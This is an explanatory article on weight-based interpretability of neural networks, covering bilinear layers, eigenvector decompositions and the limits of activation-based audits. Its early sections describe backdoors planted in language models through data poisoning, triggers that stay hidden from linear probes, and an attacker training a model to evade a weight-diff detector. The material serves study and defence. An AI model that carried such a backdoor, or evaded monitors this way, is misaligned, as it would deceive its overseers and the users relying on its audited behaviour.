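# Decomposing neural network weights to support claims about every input

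## Weights, activations and claims about every input

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a trained neural network does in terms of its internal computations. In most work in the field, researchers run a network on a collection of inputs, record its activations (the numbers it computes for each input), and look for structure in them. A smaller body of work starts from the weights, the numbers that the network learned in training and uses on every input. This approach is attractive because a conclusion correctly drawn from the weights might hold for inputs that nobody has tried. How widely it holds depends on the kind of network and on exactly what the conclusion states, including which inputs count as "every input".

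### Layers, weights and activations

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors step by step. One common kind of layer is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. It multiplies its input vector $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$, applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each entry of the result on its own, and multiplies the outcome by a second matrix $P$:

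$$y = P\,\sigma(Wx)$$

A common choice for $\sigma$ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry of $\sigma(Wx)$ is a neuron. Without $\sigma$, the two matrices could be replaced by the single matrix $PW$, and stacking such layers would have no benefit.

Attention, the other main kind of layer, moves information between positions in the text. For each position, it scores the earlier positions by comparing vectors through two weight matrices, turns the scores into proportions, and adds up transformed copies of the earlier vectors in those proportions. The proportions change with every text even though the matrices stay fixed. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which alternate attention and MLP layers.

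The entries of $W$ and $P$ are weights, or parameters. Training sets them, and afterwards they are the same on every input. The vectors $x$, $Wx$ and $y$ are activations, which are defined only for a particular input.

A weight matrix with thousands of rows and columns is hard to think about as one object, so work on weights mostly consists of breaking matrices into simpler ones. The simplest is a rank-one matrix, the product $uv^\top$ of two vectors. It maps an input $x$ to $(v^\top x)\,u$, a multiple of $u$ that depends on how far $x$ points along $v$. Every matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices in infinitely many ways, so writing down one such sum doesn't explain what the matrix does. It is harder to find a sum whose terms each do something a person can recognise.

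A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as "this text is in French", usually as a direction in activation space. Networks appear to represent more features than they have dimensions by letting these directions overlap, which is called superposition. This overlap causes interference. For example, if three feature directions lie in a plane 120 degrees apart, activating one with strength 1 also produces a reading of −0.5 along each of the other two.

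Sparse autoencoders are a standard tool for separating overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that converts an activation vector into a much longer vector of mostly zeros, then rebuilds the original as a weighted sum of learned directions. A transcoder has a similar structure but predicts a layer's output from its input, so it can stand in for the layer. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reported successful training on language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), from the online interpretability series Transformer Circuits Thread, later used a version that spans several layers to graph an 18-layer model's computation on chosen prompts. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders both learn from sampled activations. According to *Paper Summary*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire about its own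 weight-based method, sparse autoencoders decode only "the inputs and outputs of computations on the dataset". The transcoder work separates its circuits into input-dependent and input-invariant terms, but the input-invariant terms are properties of the transcoder, which is itself an approximation fitted to data.

### What a sample of activations leaves out

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In a small example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), a model learns to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. The attacker puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front of a fraction of the training examples and changes their targets so that the model learns to agree with the user's suggestion. The trained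 model still gets about 88% of ordinary questions right, as it would without the attack, but it follows the wrong suggestion nearly every time the phrase is in front.

The model looks ordinary to an auditor who samples ordinary questions. The auditor also has no realistic chance of guessing the phrase, which is four tokens long and drawn from a vocabulary of 49,152. There are about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ such sequences, so trying them all at a million per second would take roughly 185,000 years, and the auditor doesn't know that the phrase has four tokens.

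Testing a model on a large sample can show that failures are rare on similar inputs, but not that they never happen. If $n$ independent prompts from some distribution produce no failure, then with 95% confidence the failure rate on that distribution is below about $3/n$. For a million prompts, that is three in a million. The model could still fail on a trigger phrase that appears once in 10¹⁵ ordinary prompts, and an attacker who knows the phrase can include it in every prompt.

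In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor that made any of the models produce gibberish after a trigger, although 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents amounted to 0.00016% of the training tokens. In separate experiments with a trigger that switches the model's language, they found that the model mostly behaved normally on look-alike triggers, so a tester who tries a phrase close to the real trigger may not notice the backdoor.

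Activations may not reveal a backdoor even on an input that triggers it. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined an 8-billion-parameter model with a harmless nine-token Latin trigger that makes it switch from English to French. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, still classified the triggered text as English through the middle and later layers. A monitor that checked those layers for signs of French would have missed the switch.

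Auditors can use optimisation to search for an input that makes the model misbehave, which is better than sampling blindly. The results Khilar reviews are mixed. In one competition, gradient-based search recovered about 16% of triggers, no better than a simple baseline. A more recent method detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. Anyone can check a trigger that a search finds, but a failed search doesn't show that no trigger exists.

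Like tests, explanations based on activations may not hold for inputs that were not examined. Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021 that the examples that most activate a neuron can suggest conflicting meanings on different datasets, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) recounts. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) reports on transformers trained on tasks such as balancing brackets. Versions with simplified internal states matched the original models less closely on inputs that differed systematically from the training data. In some cases the simplified versions generalised better than the originals, so an auditor relying on them would credit the model with a rule it never learned.

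Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are open to similar doubts. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) concludes that the reconstruction objective doesn't explicitly guarantee how a sparse autoencoder's features behave outside the training distribution. Transcoders can misrepresent a layer's mechanism even within that distribution. A 2025 note by Chris Olah in the Transformer Circuits Thread argues that a transcoder can match a layer's outputs while using a different mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives an example in a toy model whose mechanism is known, where the transcoder replaces a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps. When the mechanisms differ, nothing ensures that a transcoder that matches the layer on sampled inputs will also match it on others.

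Sampled activations can still provide evidence about new inputs. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) argues that a model's internals on familiar data can help predict its behaviour on unfamiliar data, even where they do not reveal the causal mechanism. *Position* (2026), a paper that urges researchers to study training dynamics, recommends testing explanations under controlled shifts that break the competing shortcuts. Such tests catch errors that a familiar dataset hides, but they still cover only a sample of inputs, though a wider one.

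### Why having the weights is not enough

A one-dimensional network shows what the weights add:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 100\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$$

The second neuron outputs zero on every input up to 10. If all the recorded inputs lie between 0 and 10, the activations don't show what it does above 10, and the best explanation of the recorded data is $y = x$. The weights still contain the numbers 100 and −10. Similarly, the weights of a backdoored language model already determine what it will do on the trigger, whether or not anyone has typed it.

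Khilar turns this into a practical method. The method subtracts a trusted model's weights from the suspect model's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. The raw ranking is nearly useless, because two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model give rankings that correlate at 0.78. The method therefore scores each token by how far it stands out compared with a few clean fine-tunes. For the model above, the top token out of 49,152 is "ledger". On two small language models, the method identified a true trigger token for all 14 ordinary backdoors without running the suspect model.

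An attacker who penalises the statistic during training hides the trigger from the method without weakening the backdoor. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its trusted value, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time, so the method detects a correlate of the trigger rather than the mechanism behind it. An auditor can test a phrase that the method flags, but can't conclude from a miss that the model has no backdoor.

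To get assurance, one would have to work out from the weights what the network computes, and the nonlinearity makes this hard. In the one-dimensional network, it is easy to see which inputs activate the second neuron. But a layer with 512 ReLU neurons has up to 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, combinations of neurons that are on and off, and it applies a different matrix to its input under each combination. The inputs to a deep layer have also passed through earlier layers of the same kind. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that element-wise nonlinearities had led earlier interpretability researchers to treat MLPs as components they could not decompose.

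Cryptography gives a harder limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) distinguishes a black-box auditor, who can only run the model, from a white-box auditor, who has its complete description. A malicious trainer can use a digital signature scheme to put a backdoor into any model, and the black-box auditor cannot detect it. The 2022 result for the white-box auditor covered only particular learning algorithms that work over random features.

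*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the white-box case to a class of deep networks. The backdoor is a secret vector $z$, not a trigger phrase, and adding $z$ to an input barely changes the output. Honest and backdoored networks have nearly the same distribution of weights, so no test can reliably tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power. Honest networks also have different inputs that give nearly equal outputs. The claim "no two different inputs give nearly equal outputs" is therefore false of both kinds of network, and their weights determine that it is false. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, however, an auditor who has every weight but not the secret cannot find a counterexample in a feasible time.

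The theorem requires a frozen random first layer that compresses integer inputs, followed by layers that neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. Ordinary language models do not meet these conditions. Khilar adds that such results assume an attacker who constructs the weights, while an attacker who only poisons data has to rely on training to create the backdoor. These results still rule out a general guarantee that having the weights is enough to support claims about every input.

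### Four grades of claim

"This holds for all inputs" can mean several things of very different strength. Let the function $f(x) = 2x_1x_2$ stand in for a layer with two inputs and one output. Four kinds of claim about it can all be true at once:

| Grade | What it asserts | Example for $f(x) = 2x_1x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identity | The original equals its decomposition, whatever the input | $2x_1x_2 = \tfrac12(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac12(x_1-x_2)^2$ |
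| Worst-case bound | No input in a stated set exceeds a proven limit | If $x_1^2 + x_2^2 \le 1$, then $f(x)$ lies between −1 and 1 |
| Average-case claim | The mean over a stated distribution has a certain value | If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent standard normal variables, the mean of $f(x)$ is 0 |
| Sampled regularity | A pattern holds on the inputs that somebody tested | On 10,000 recorded inputs, $f(x)$ never exceeded 0.2 |

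An exact identity holds for every input, but it may be uninformative. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces plus a remainder. The sum is exact because the paper defines the remainder as whatever the pieces leave over. Knowing which pieces a given input needs is more informative, but a separate network learns to estimate that from data. Those estimates describe a regularity in the sampled inputs, and the exactness of the sum does not guarantee that the regularity holds for every input.

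An explanation also stops being exact when someone drops the small terms to make it readable. In the example above, keeping only $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)^2$ leaves an error of $\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)^2$, which reaches 1 on the unit disc, the same as the maximum of $f$ there. A simplified explanation therefore needs a bound on what it leaves out. Pearce and colleagues suggested in 2024 that one "could plausibly prove bounds" by measuring the leftover weights, but they did not give a proof.

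An average computed from a network's weights does not guarantee how the network behaves on every input. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) compute the average similarity of two networks over random Gaussian inputs without drawing any inputs, so the result has no sampling error. In a small image classifier, their measure registers a backdoor that clean test accuracy misses. But the value at a single input can be far from the average. For example, the mean of $f$ over normal inputs is 0, while $f(3,3) = 18$. If an error that is never negative has a mean of 0.01, then at most 1% of draws from that distribution can have an error of 1 or more, but an attacker needs only one such input and can search for it instead of drawing at random.

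Khilar's method shows that work on weights can also produce a pattern observed only in a sample. The method takes only the weights as input, but the evidence for it is that it worked on a set of trained models.

### Which inputs "every" covers

A worst-case bound is meaningful only for a specified set of inputs. If the set is all pairs of real numbers, the claim "the output of $f$ never exceeds $c$" is false for every $c$. For a language model, there are at least three candidates for the set.

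The first is all token sequences up to a given length. These are the inputs a user can send to a text model, and a safety claim should ultimately cover them. The set is finite, but with a vocabulary of 49,152 there are about 8 × 10⁴⁶ sequences of ten tokens. The sequences also have no convenient geometry that a proof could use.

Another candidate is the set of all vectors of norm (length) at most $R$ entering a particular layer. This set is infinite but much easier to handle, because it is a ball, and linear algebra can often find the largest value of a function on a ball. For $f$, this value is $R^2$.

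The layer actually receives the vectors that earlier layers produce from all those token sequences. Nobody can list these vectors or describe exactly the shape of the set they form.

A bound over the ball of radius $R$ holds for every vector the layer receives if the ball contains them all, which must be proved separately. If a researcher sets $R$ to the largest norm in a million recorded activations, containment is established only for that sample, and so is any claim that depends on it. Some architectures make the proof easy. Many transformers rescale each vector just before a layer so that its root-mean-square entry is 1, which caps the norm at $\sqrt{d}$ for a vector with $d$ entries, before any learned scaling. An $R$ derived from this cap holds for every token sequence.

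A sound bound can be loose because it covers vectors that the layer never receives. Suppose the layer computes $f$ and only ever receives vectors in the unit disc whose second entry lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Its output then stays within about 0.2 of zero, while the bound over the whole disc is 1, about five times too large. In a deep network, the bound on one layer's output defines the set of inputs for the next, so the looseness accumulates. A vector in the ball that produces a dangerous output also does not prove that the real network has a fault, because there may be no text that produces that vector.

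The set of allowed inputs can determine whether a problem is hard. The first layer in the construction of Bogdanov and colleagues compresses a long vector into a shorter one. If the inputs can be any real numbers, elementary algebra is enough to find two different inputs with exactly the same output, because a compressing matrix always sends some nonzero vector to zero. If the inputs must be integers from a bounded range, finding two different inputs with even nearly the same output is as hard as breaking modern cryptography.

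The algebra for $f$ was easy because $f$ only multiplies its inputs together. One way to make claims about every input is to train networks built from such functions. A bilinear layer, for example, multiplies two linear functions of its input and applies no other nonlinearity, so linear algebra can analyse its weights exactly, but the network has to be trained with such layers from the start. Parameter decomposition instead splits the weights of an ordinary network into simple parts, so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input. It applies to existing models, but it relies on data to identify which parts the network needs for each input.

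## Reading a single bilinear layer from its weights

Many current language models use a gated linear unit in place of the plain MLP layer. It multiplies its input by two weight matrices, $W$ and $V$, applies a nonlinear function to one of the results, and then multiplies the two results together entry by entry. A bilinear layer is a gated linear unit without the nonlinear function:

$$g(x) = (Wx) \odot (Vx), \qquad y = P\,g(x)$$

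Here $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, each entry of $g(x)$ is a neuron, and the down-projection matrix $P$ combines the neurons into the output $y$. Language models with bilinear layers perform almost as well as those with the usual gated layers.

Sharkey (2023) pointed out in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* that linear operations and a three-way array of weights fully describe a bilinear layer. Pearce and colleagues (ICLR 2025) developed this into a procedure for finding which input directions drive a given output, and tried it on image classifiers and small language models.

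Sharkey also explains why it helps to leave out the nonlinear function. A ReLU layer also multiplies $Wx$ by a vector, in this case one of ones and zeros that marks which neurons are on. But the only general way to find that vector is to run the layer on the input, so writing the layer as a product doesn't help explain it. In a bilinear layer, the multiplier is a linear function of the input, so one can study its matrix without choosing an input.

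### From two matrices to a tensor

Write $W_a$ and $V_a$ for row $a$ of each matrix. Neuron $a$ multiplies two weighted sums of the input's entries, and expanding the product gives one term for each pair of entries:

$$g_a(x) = (W_a \cdot x)(V_a \cdot x) = \sum_{i,j} b_{aij}\, x_i x_j, \qquad b_{aij} = w_{ai} v_{aj}$$

The numbers $b_{aij}$ form the bilinear tensor. For a fixed neuron $a$, they form the neuron's interaction matrix, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the weight on the product $x_i x_j$. Applying $P$ along the neuron index turns the bilinear tensor into a tensor for the layer's outputs. With 512 inputs and 512 neurons, the bilinear tensor has about 134 million entries, while $W$ and $V$ together contain only 524,288 numbers, so in practice one computes only the parts one needs.

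The formula is an exact identity, so it holds even for vectors that the layer never receives in use. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) likewise calls the tensor an exact description that permits analysis from the weights alone. But TensorLens, which the survey also covers, writes an entire transformer as one tensor that changes with the input, so it describes what the model does on one text at a time.

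The pairwise form carries over from input entries to features. If an input is a weighted sum of feature directions, $x = \sum_i a_i d_i$, then

$$g(x) = \sum_{i,j} a_i a_j\,(Wd_i) \odot (Vd_j)$$

With three active features, the output is the sum of three self-interactions and three interactions between different features, so one can study each of the six terms separately. Sharkey contrasts this with a standard MLP, where the effect of one feature depends on all the others at once and no such sum exists.

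Half of the information in an interaction matrix is redundant. Since $x_i x_j$ and $x_j x_i$ are the same number, only the total $b_{aij} + b_{aji}$ affects the output. One can therefore replace both entries by their average:

$$b_{aij} = \tfrac12\,(w_{ai}v_{aj} + w_{aj}v_{ai})$$

The discarded part is an antisymmetric matrix $A$, meaning that $A^\top = -A$. It contributes nothing on any input, because $x^\top A x$ is a single number and so equals its transpose, $x^\top A^\top x = -x^\top A x$, which means it must be zero. Discarding $A$ also removes an ambiguity, since swapping $W$ and $V$ changes the original matrices but not the function. It also makes the next step possible, because a symmetric matrix always has real eigenvalues and perpendicular eigenvectors.

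Without biases, the layer gives the same output for $x$ and $-x$, and doubling the input quadruples the output. Some tasks need linear terms or a fixed threshold, which biases provide:

$$(Wx + b) \odot (Vx + c) = Wx \odot Vx \;+\; c \odot Wx \;+\; b \odot Vx \;+\; b \odot c$$

To analyse such a layer, one appends $b$ to $W$ and $c$ to $V$ as extra columns, and appends 1 to the input. The result is a bilinear layer without biases, so everything above applies to it. Pearce and colleagues left biases out of most of their models because doing so did not harm performance. They also note that training often fails to use the flexibility that biases offer.

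### Eigenvectors for a chosen output direction

The procedure starts with a choice of output direction $u$. In a classifier, $u$ could be the vector that reads the score for the digit 5 from the layer's output. Weighting the neurons' interaction matrices by how much each neuron contributes along $u$, and adding them up, gives a single symmetric matrix $Q$ with

$$u \cdot y = x^\top Q x$$

The spectral theorem of linear algebra then guarantees that $Q$ has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors $v_1, \dots, v_d$ of length 1, where $d$ is the dimension of the input, with real eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$. In terms of these, the output is a sum of squares:

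$$u \cdot y = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \lambda_i\,(v_i^\top x)^2$$

The cross terms between different directions have disappeared, so each eigenvector's contribution depends only on the size of the input's component along it. The sign of the eigenvalue determines whether that contribution raises or lowers the output.

A layer with two inputs and one neuron is small enough to do by hand. Let the neuron's rows be $w = (2, 0)$ and $v = (1, 1)$, and let $u$ simply read the neuron. The output is $2x_1(x_1 + x_2) = 2x_1^2 + 2x_1x_2$. The outer product of $w$ and $v$, and its symmetric part, are

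$$wv^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of $Q$ solve $\lambda^2 - 2\lambda - 1 = 0$, so they are $1 + \sqrt2 \approx 2.414$ and $1 - \sqrt2 \approx -0.414$. The eigenvectors are about $(0.924, 0.383)$ and $(-0.383, 0.924)$, which gives

$$2x_1^2 + 2x_1x_2 \approx 2.414\,(0.924x_1 + 0.383x_2)^2 - 0.414\,(-0.383x_1 + 0.924x_2)^2$$

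At $x = (1, 1)$ the first term is about 4.12 and the second about −0.12, which add up to the correct value of 4. The second term contributes little here, but it dominates at $x = (1, -2)$, where the first term is only 0.06, the second is −2.06, and the true output is −2. The size of an eigenvalue limits how much its direction can contribute, and the actual contribution depends on the input.

For the earlier example $f(x) = 2x_1x_2$, the same procedure gives eigenvalues 1 and −1, with eigenvectors along the two diagonals.

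Real layers have hundreds of eigenvectors for each output direction, so the method is useful only if a few of them account for most of the output. Keeping the $k$ eigenvalues of largest magnitude gives the best rank-$k$ approximation to the matrix $Q$. The error on any input is at most the magnitude of the largest omitted eigenvalue times the input's squared length. A different choice might better approximate the outputs on a particular collection of inputs.

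### Starting from known features, or from none

The eigenvector procedure assumes that the analyst has a meaningful output direction but knows nothing about the input. Pearce and colleagues also describe what to do when features are available for both the input and the output, and when they are available for neither.

With features on both sides, no eigenvectors are necessary. The analyst rewrites the tensor in terms of the features:

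$$\tilde b_{abc} = \sum_{i,j,k} f^{\text{out}}_{ai}\, b_{ijk}\, f^{\text{in}}_{bj}\, f^{\text{in}}_{ck}$$

Each number $\tilde b_{abc}$ measures how strongly input features $b$ and $c$ together drive output feature $a$. The features can be as simple as tokens. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, an earlier version of the work, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) examined a one-layer transformer trained on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. They looked for pairs of tokens that make a quotation mark more likely, where the first token reaches the layer through an attention head. For one head, 99 of the 100 largest weights paired a verb of speech, such as "say" or "whisper", with a comma or a colon.

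When the features come from sparse autoencoders, the numbers $\tilde b_{abc}$ still follow exactly from the layer's weights and the feature directions. But the features don't reconstruct the input exactly, so the sum over feature pairs does not exactly equal the layer's output. A dictionary of 2,048 features also has about 2.1 million pairs for each output feature, though only 465 of them contribute on an input where 30 features are active.

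With no features at all, one can apply higher-order singular value decomposition, which Sharkey had suggested in 2023. In its simplest form, one flattens the tensor into a matrix with a row for each output and a column for each pair of inputs, then takes the ordinary singular value decomposition. This yields a ranked list of output directions, each with its own interaction matrix:

$$B = \sum_i \sigma_i\; u^{(i)} \otimes Q^{(i)}$$

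The eigenvector procedure then applies to each $Q^{(i)}$. In a classifier of handwritten digits, the top direction separated digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a prominent horizontal one, mainly 5. The next direction separated digits by the orientation of the top stroke. Pearce and colleagues did not find these directions easier to interpret than those for single digits, and the less important ones were harder to describe. They expect the method to become more useful, but also to require more computation, as the number of outputs grows.

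### Handwritten digits

The main image experiments use MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each a grid of 784 greyscale pixels. The classifier of Pearce and colleagues maps the pixels linearly to 512 dimensions, applies one bilinear layer with 512 neurons, and maps the result linearly to ten scores, one for each digit. Each score is therefore a quadratic function of the pixels, so the decomposition covers the whole path from image to score, and one can display every eigenvector as an image.

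For each digit, only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues differ noticeably from zero. For the digit 5, the largest is 0.14 and the most negative is −0.18. The top two positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal stroke at the top of a 5 in two different positions, and the next two respond to its lower part. The negative eigenvectors mostly respond to evidence against a 5, such as an upward curve in the top right. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, the top eigenvectors respond to edges, such as those around the gap between trouser legs.

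Such an image needs careful reading because the formula squares the overlap between the input and the eigenvector. An input that matches only the positive part or only the negative part of the eigenvector gives a large value, while an input that matches both gives a small one.

The small eigenvalues matter little for test accuracy. In the version by Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, keeping only ten eigenvectors per digit lowered the accuracy of a model of width 300 by less than one percentage point. The other 290 could still matter on images outside the test set, as the second eigenvector did in the two-input example.

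The eigenvectors are also fairly stable. Across five training runs with different random starting weights, the top eigenvectors had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, with higher similarity in wider models. Eigenvectors from models of different widths are less similar. In the earlier version, the best matches between a model of width 30 and one of width 300 had similarities of 0.5 to 0.6, though some still looked alike.

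In *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, Abohwo and Mosen (2025) repeated the analysis on a gated layer with a mild nonlinearity. Its most important eigenvectors had a similarity of at least 0.95 to those of a bilinear layer. The patterns therefore do not depend on the layer being exactly bilinear, but the sum of squares is only an approximation for the modified layer.

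#### Overfitting that test accuracy hides

The eigenvectors can reveal flaws in a model before anyone tests it. When Pearce and colleagues trained classifiers without regularisation (measures that discourage a model from memorising its training data), the top eigenvectors had large values on scattered pixels near the edge of the image, where digits rarely reach. When they added random noise to the training images, the top eigenvectors looked like digits instead. Test accuracy rose only from 97.6% to 98.1%, so the problem would have been hard to notice from accuracy alone.

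Other common remedies failed. Shifting, rotating or blurring the training images changed the shape of the patches but did not remove them. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, had little effect even at high rates. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, reduced the number of important eigenvalues but did not clean up the eigenvectors. The paper's main text reports that input noise also reduces this number, but measurements in an appendix show an increase.

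To show that the patches affect the model's behaviour, the researchers used them to construct a mask, a fixed pattern that can be added to any image to push the classifier towards a chosen digit. They computed the mask from the pseudoinverse (a generalised matrix inverse) of a set of top eigenvectors, so that it has a dot product of 1 with one eigenvector and 0 with the others. Adding an eigenvector itself would not be precise enough, because eigenvectors for different digits overlap and the pattern could activate several of them. Computing the mask requires no training and no run of the model.

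For the unregularised model, they confined the mask to border pixels that are active in less than 1% of images. This mask reduced accuracy more than random masks did, and the model misclassified more images as the target digit. Masks for the digit 3 also worked on a model trained with noise, although they did not look like a 3. These tests measure the average effect over images and compare the masks with shuffled versions. They show that the eigenvectors have a causal effect on the model's classifications, but they don't show that these masks are the most damaging possible.

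#### Recovering a known rule

Finding a rule that someone has hidden in a model is a harder test of the method. In 2023 Stephen Casper published a challenge to work out how a network labels MNIST images. The hidden rule was to output "true" if an image closely resembles one particular picture of a 1 or its negative, with dark and light swapped. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the challenge with a combination of methods, but they needed the dataset and a hint.

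The eigenvector method does not apply to Casper's network, so Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear model on the same task. They took the difference between the "true" and "false" scores as the output direction. One eigenvalue, 0.19, was much larger than the others shown, which were 0.02, −0.02 and −0.04. Its eigenvector looked like the hidden picture, positive on the strokes of the 1 and negative around them. The picture has a large positive overlap with this eigenvector, and the picture's negative has a large negative overlap. Squaring the overlap gives both a high score, as the rule requires. A learned bias set the threshold between "true" and "false", and without biases the model generalised poorly.

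The small eigenvalues in this model came from overfitting and disappeared with stronger regularisation. The experiment is good evidence that the method can recover a rule from the weights alone. It is also a favourable case, because the rule is one squared similarity, which a bilinear layer can represent with a single eigenvector. The researchers also knew the answer in advance.

#### Explaining single predictions

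The same sum of squares explains individual predictions. The model mislabels one test image, a 2 with a flat top stroke and a steep diagonal, as a 7. The image activates the top eigenvector for 7 more strongly than those for 2, which respond to a curved top and a more slanted stroke. A badly drawn 5 matches the positive eigenvectors for 5, 6 and 8 about equally well, but the model still labels it correctly because the negative eigenvectors suppress 5 much less than 6 or 8.

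### Where output directions come from in deeper models

The choice of output direction was obvious in the digit classifier, but a middle layer in a deep network passes its output to later layers, and it isn't clear in advance which directions in that output are meaningful.

The last layer of a language model is the easiest case, because each token in the vocabulary has a vector that gives its score. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg tried this on their one-layer transformer with the token "swim". At first the eigenvectors mostly captured grammar that applies to any verb, so the researchers subtracted the average vector of nine other verbs, such as "run" and "climb", from the vector for "swim". With the resulting vector, one positive eigenvector responded to stories about aquatic animals, and a negative one responded to water in which nobody swims, such as puddles and baths.

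One can analyze a network made only of bilinear layers backwards from the last layer, without using data. Each eigenvector of the last layer is a direction in the previous layer's output, so it can serve as an output direction for analyzing that layer. In a two-layer digit classifier, the score for 6 depended mainly on one positive and one negative eigenvector in the second layer. In the first layer, the positive one was linked to sharp strokes typical of a 6, and the negative one was activated by vague shapes resembling a 6. The researchers suggest that the model uses this pair to reject digits that only roughly look like a 6.

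The number of eigenvectors multiplies with each layer. A two-layer model of width 300 has up to 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors per digit, and a six-layer model of width 512 would have about $10^{16}$. The method also doesn't handle attention.

For middle layers of transformers, Pearce and colleagues therefore take output directions from sparse autoencoders, so the analysis depends on sampled activations again. For a fixed direction $u$, the sum of squares is exact for every vector that could enter the layer. But the sample affects whether $u$ is meaningful and whether the dictionary contains the direction that matters for a rare input. A behaviour that never occurred in the sample, such as a response to a backdoor trigger, may have no direction in the dictionary, and then nobody would think to decompose it.

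### A negation circuit and its approximation

The most detailed language example comes from a six-layer bilinear transformer with 33 million parameters, trained on TinyStories. Pearce and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the inputs and outputs of its MLP layers. In the fourth layer, they found two output features that are active on negations such as "not", "never" and "wasn't". One raises the probability of positive words like "good" and "safe", and the other raises the probability of negative words like "bad" and "sad". The two features point in almost opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.975.

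The feature called "not-good" promotes positive words. The pairs of input features that drive it most strongly combine a negation feature with a feature that promotes negative words. Neither kind had much effect on its own, so the layer works roughly like an AND gate. If the text so far makes "bad" likely and the current word is "not", the layer makes "good" more likely instead.

Two eigenvalues stood out from the rest, at 0.62 and −0.66. This fits the description, because a pure product of two perpendicular features, such as $2x_1x_2$, has exactly one positive and one negative eigenvalue of equal size. A sentiment feature on its own activates both eigenvectors about equally, and their contributions cancel. When a negation feature is also active, the input shifts towards the positive eigenvector and away from the negative one, so the output rises.

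The researchers predicted the feature's activation on sampled text using only these two eigenvectors. The prediction had a correlation of 0.66 with the true value over all inputs, and 0.76 over inputs on which the feature was active. Even the higher correlation corresponds to only about 58% of the variance. The full sum of squares would give the activation exactly, but it has too many terms to read. The researchers say they cherry-picked this circuit.

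To see whether it was typical, they tested many features in three models, each at about two thirds of its depth. One was the TinyStories model. The other two, with 162 million and 335 million parameters, were trained on FineWeb, a large collection of web text. On inputs where a feature was active, a single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65. With two eigenvectors, most features had a correlation above 0.75. The weakest approximations were mostly for features with low activations.

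How well a few eigenvectors work also depends on the sparse autoencoder. For one layer of the largest model, the researchers trained five autoencoders, each for twice as long as the last, and measured how well two eigenvectors predicted their features:

| Relative training time | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error (normalised) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
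| Mean correlation with two eigenvectors | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

All five cases used the same transformer weights and differed only in the output directions, yet the mean correlation more than tripled while the reconstruction error barely changed. An analyst who used the first autoencoder would conclude that the layer's computations are too complicated for two eigenvectors to capture, and would find little reason to doubt this in the usual measures of autoencoder quality. The trend may support the method, since better features seem to have simpler explanations. But it also means that the claim "this layer has low-rank structure" is partly about the dictionary, and so about the data used to train it.

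### When an eigenvector is not a feature

The eigenvectors of one matrix $Q$ are always perpendicular, so they cannot all match features in superposition, whose directions overlap. Suppose a layer's output is $(d_1 \cdot x)^2 + (d_2 \cdot x)^2$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are two meaningful directions of length 1 at an angle of 60 degrees. The eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5. The first eigenvector points halfway between $d_1$ and $d_2$, and the second points along their difference. The decomposition is exact, but neither eigenvector is $d_1$ or $d_2$, so someone who interprets the eigenvectors one at a time would describe a blend of the two directions and a contrast between them.

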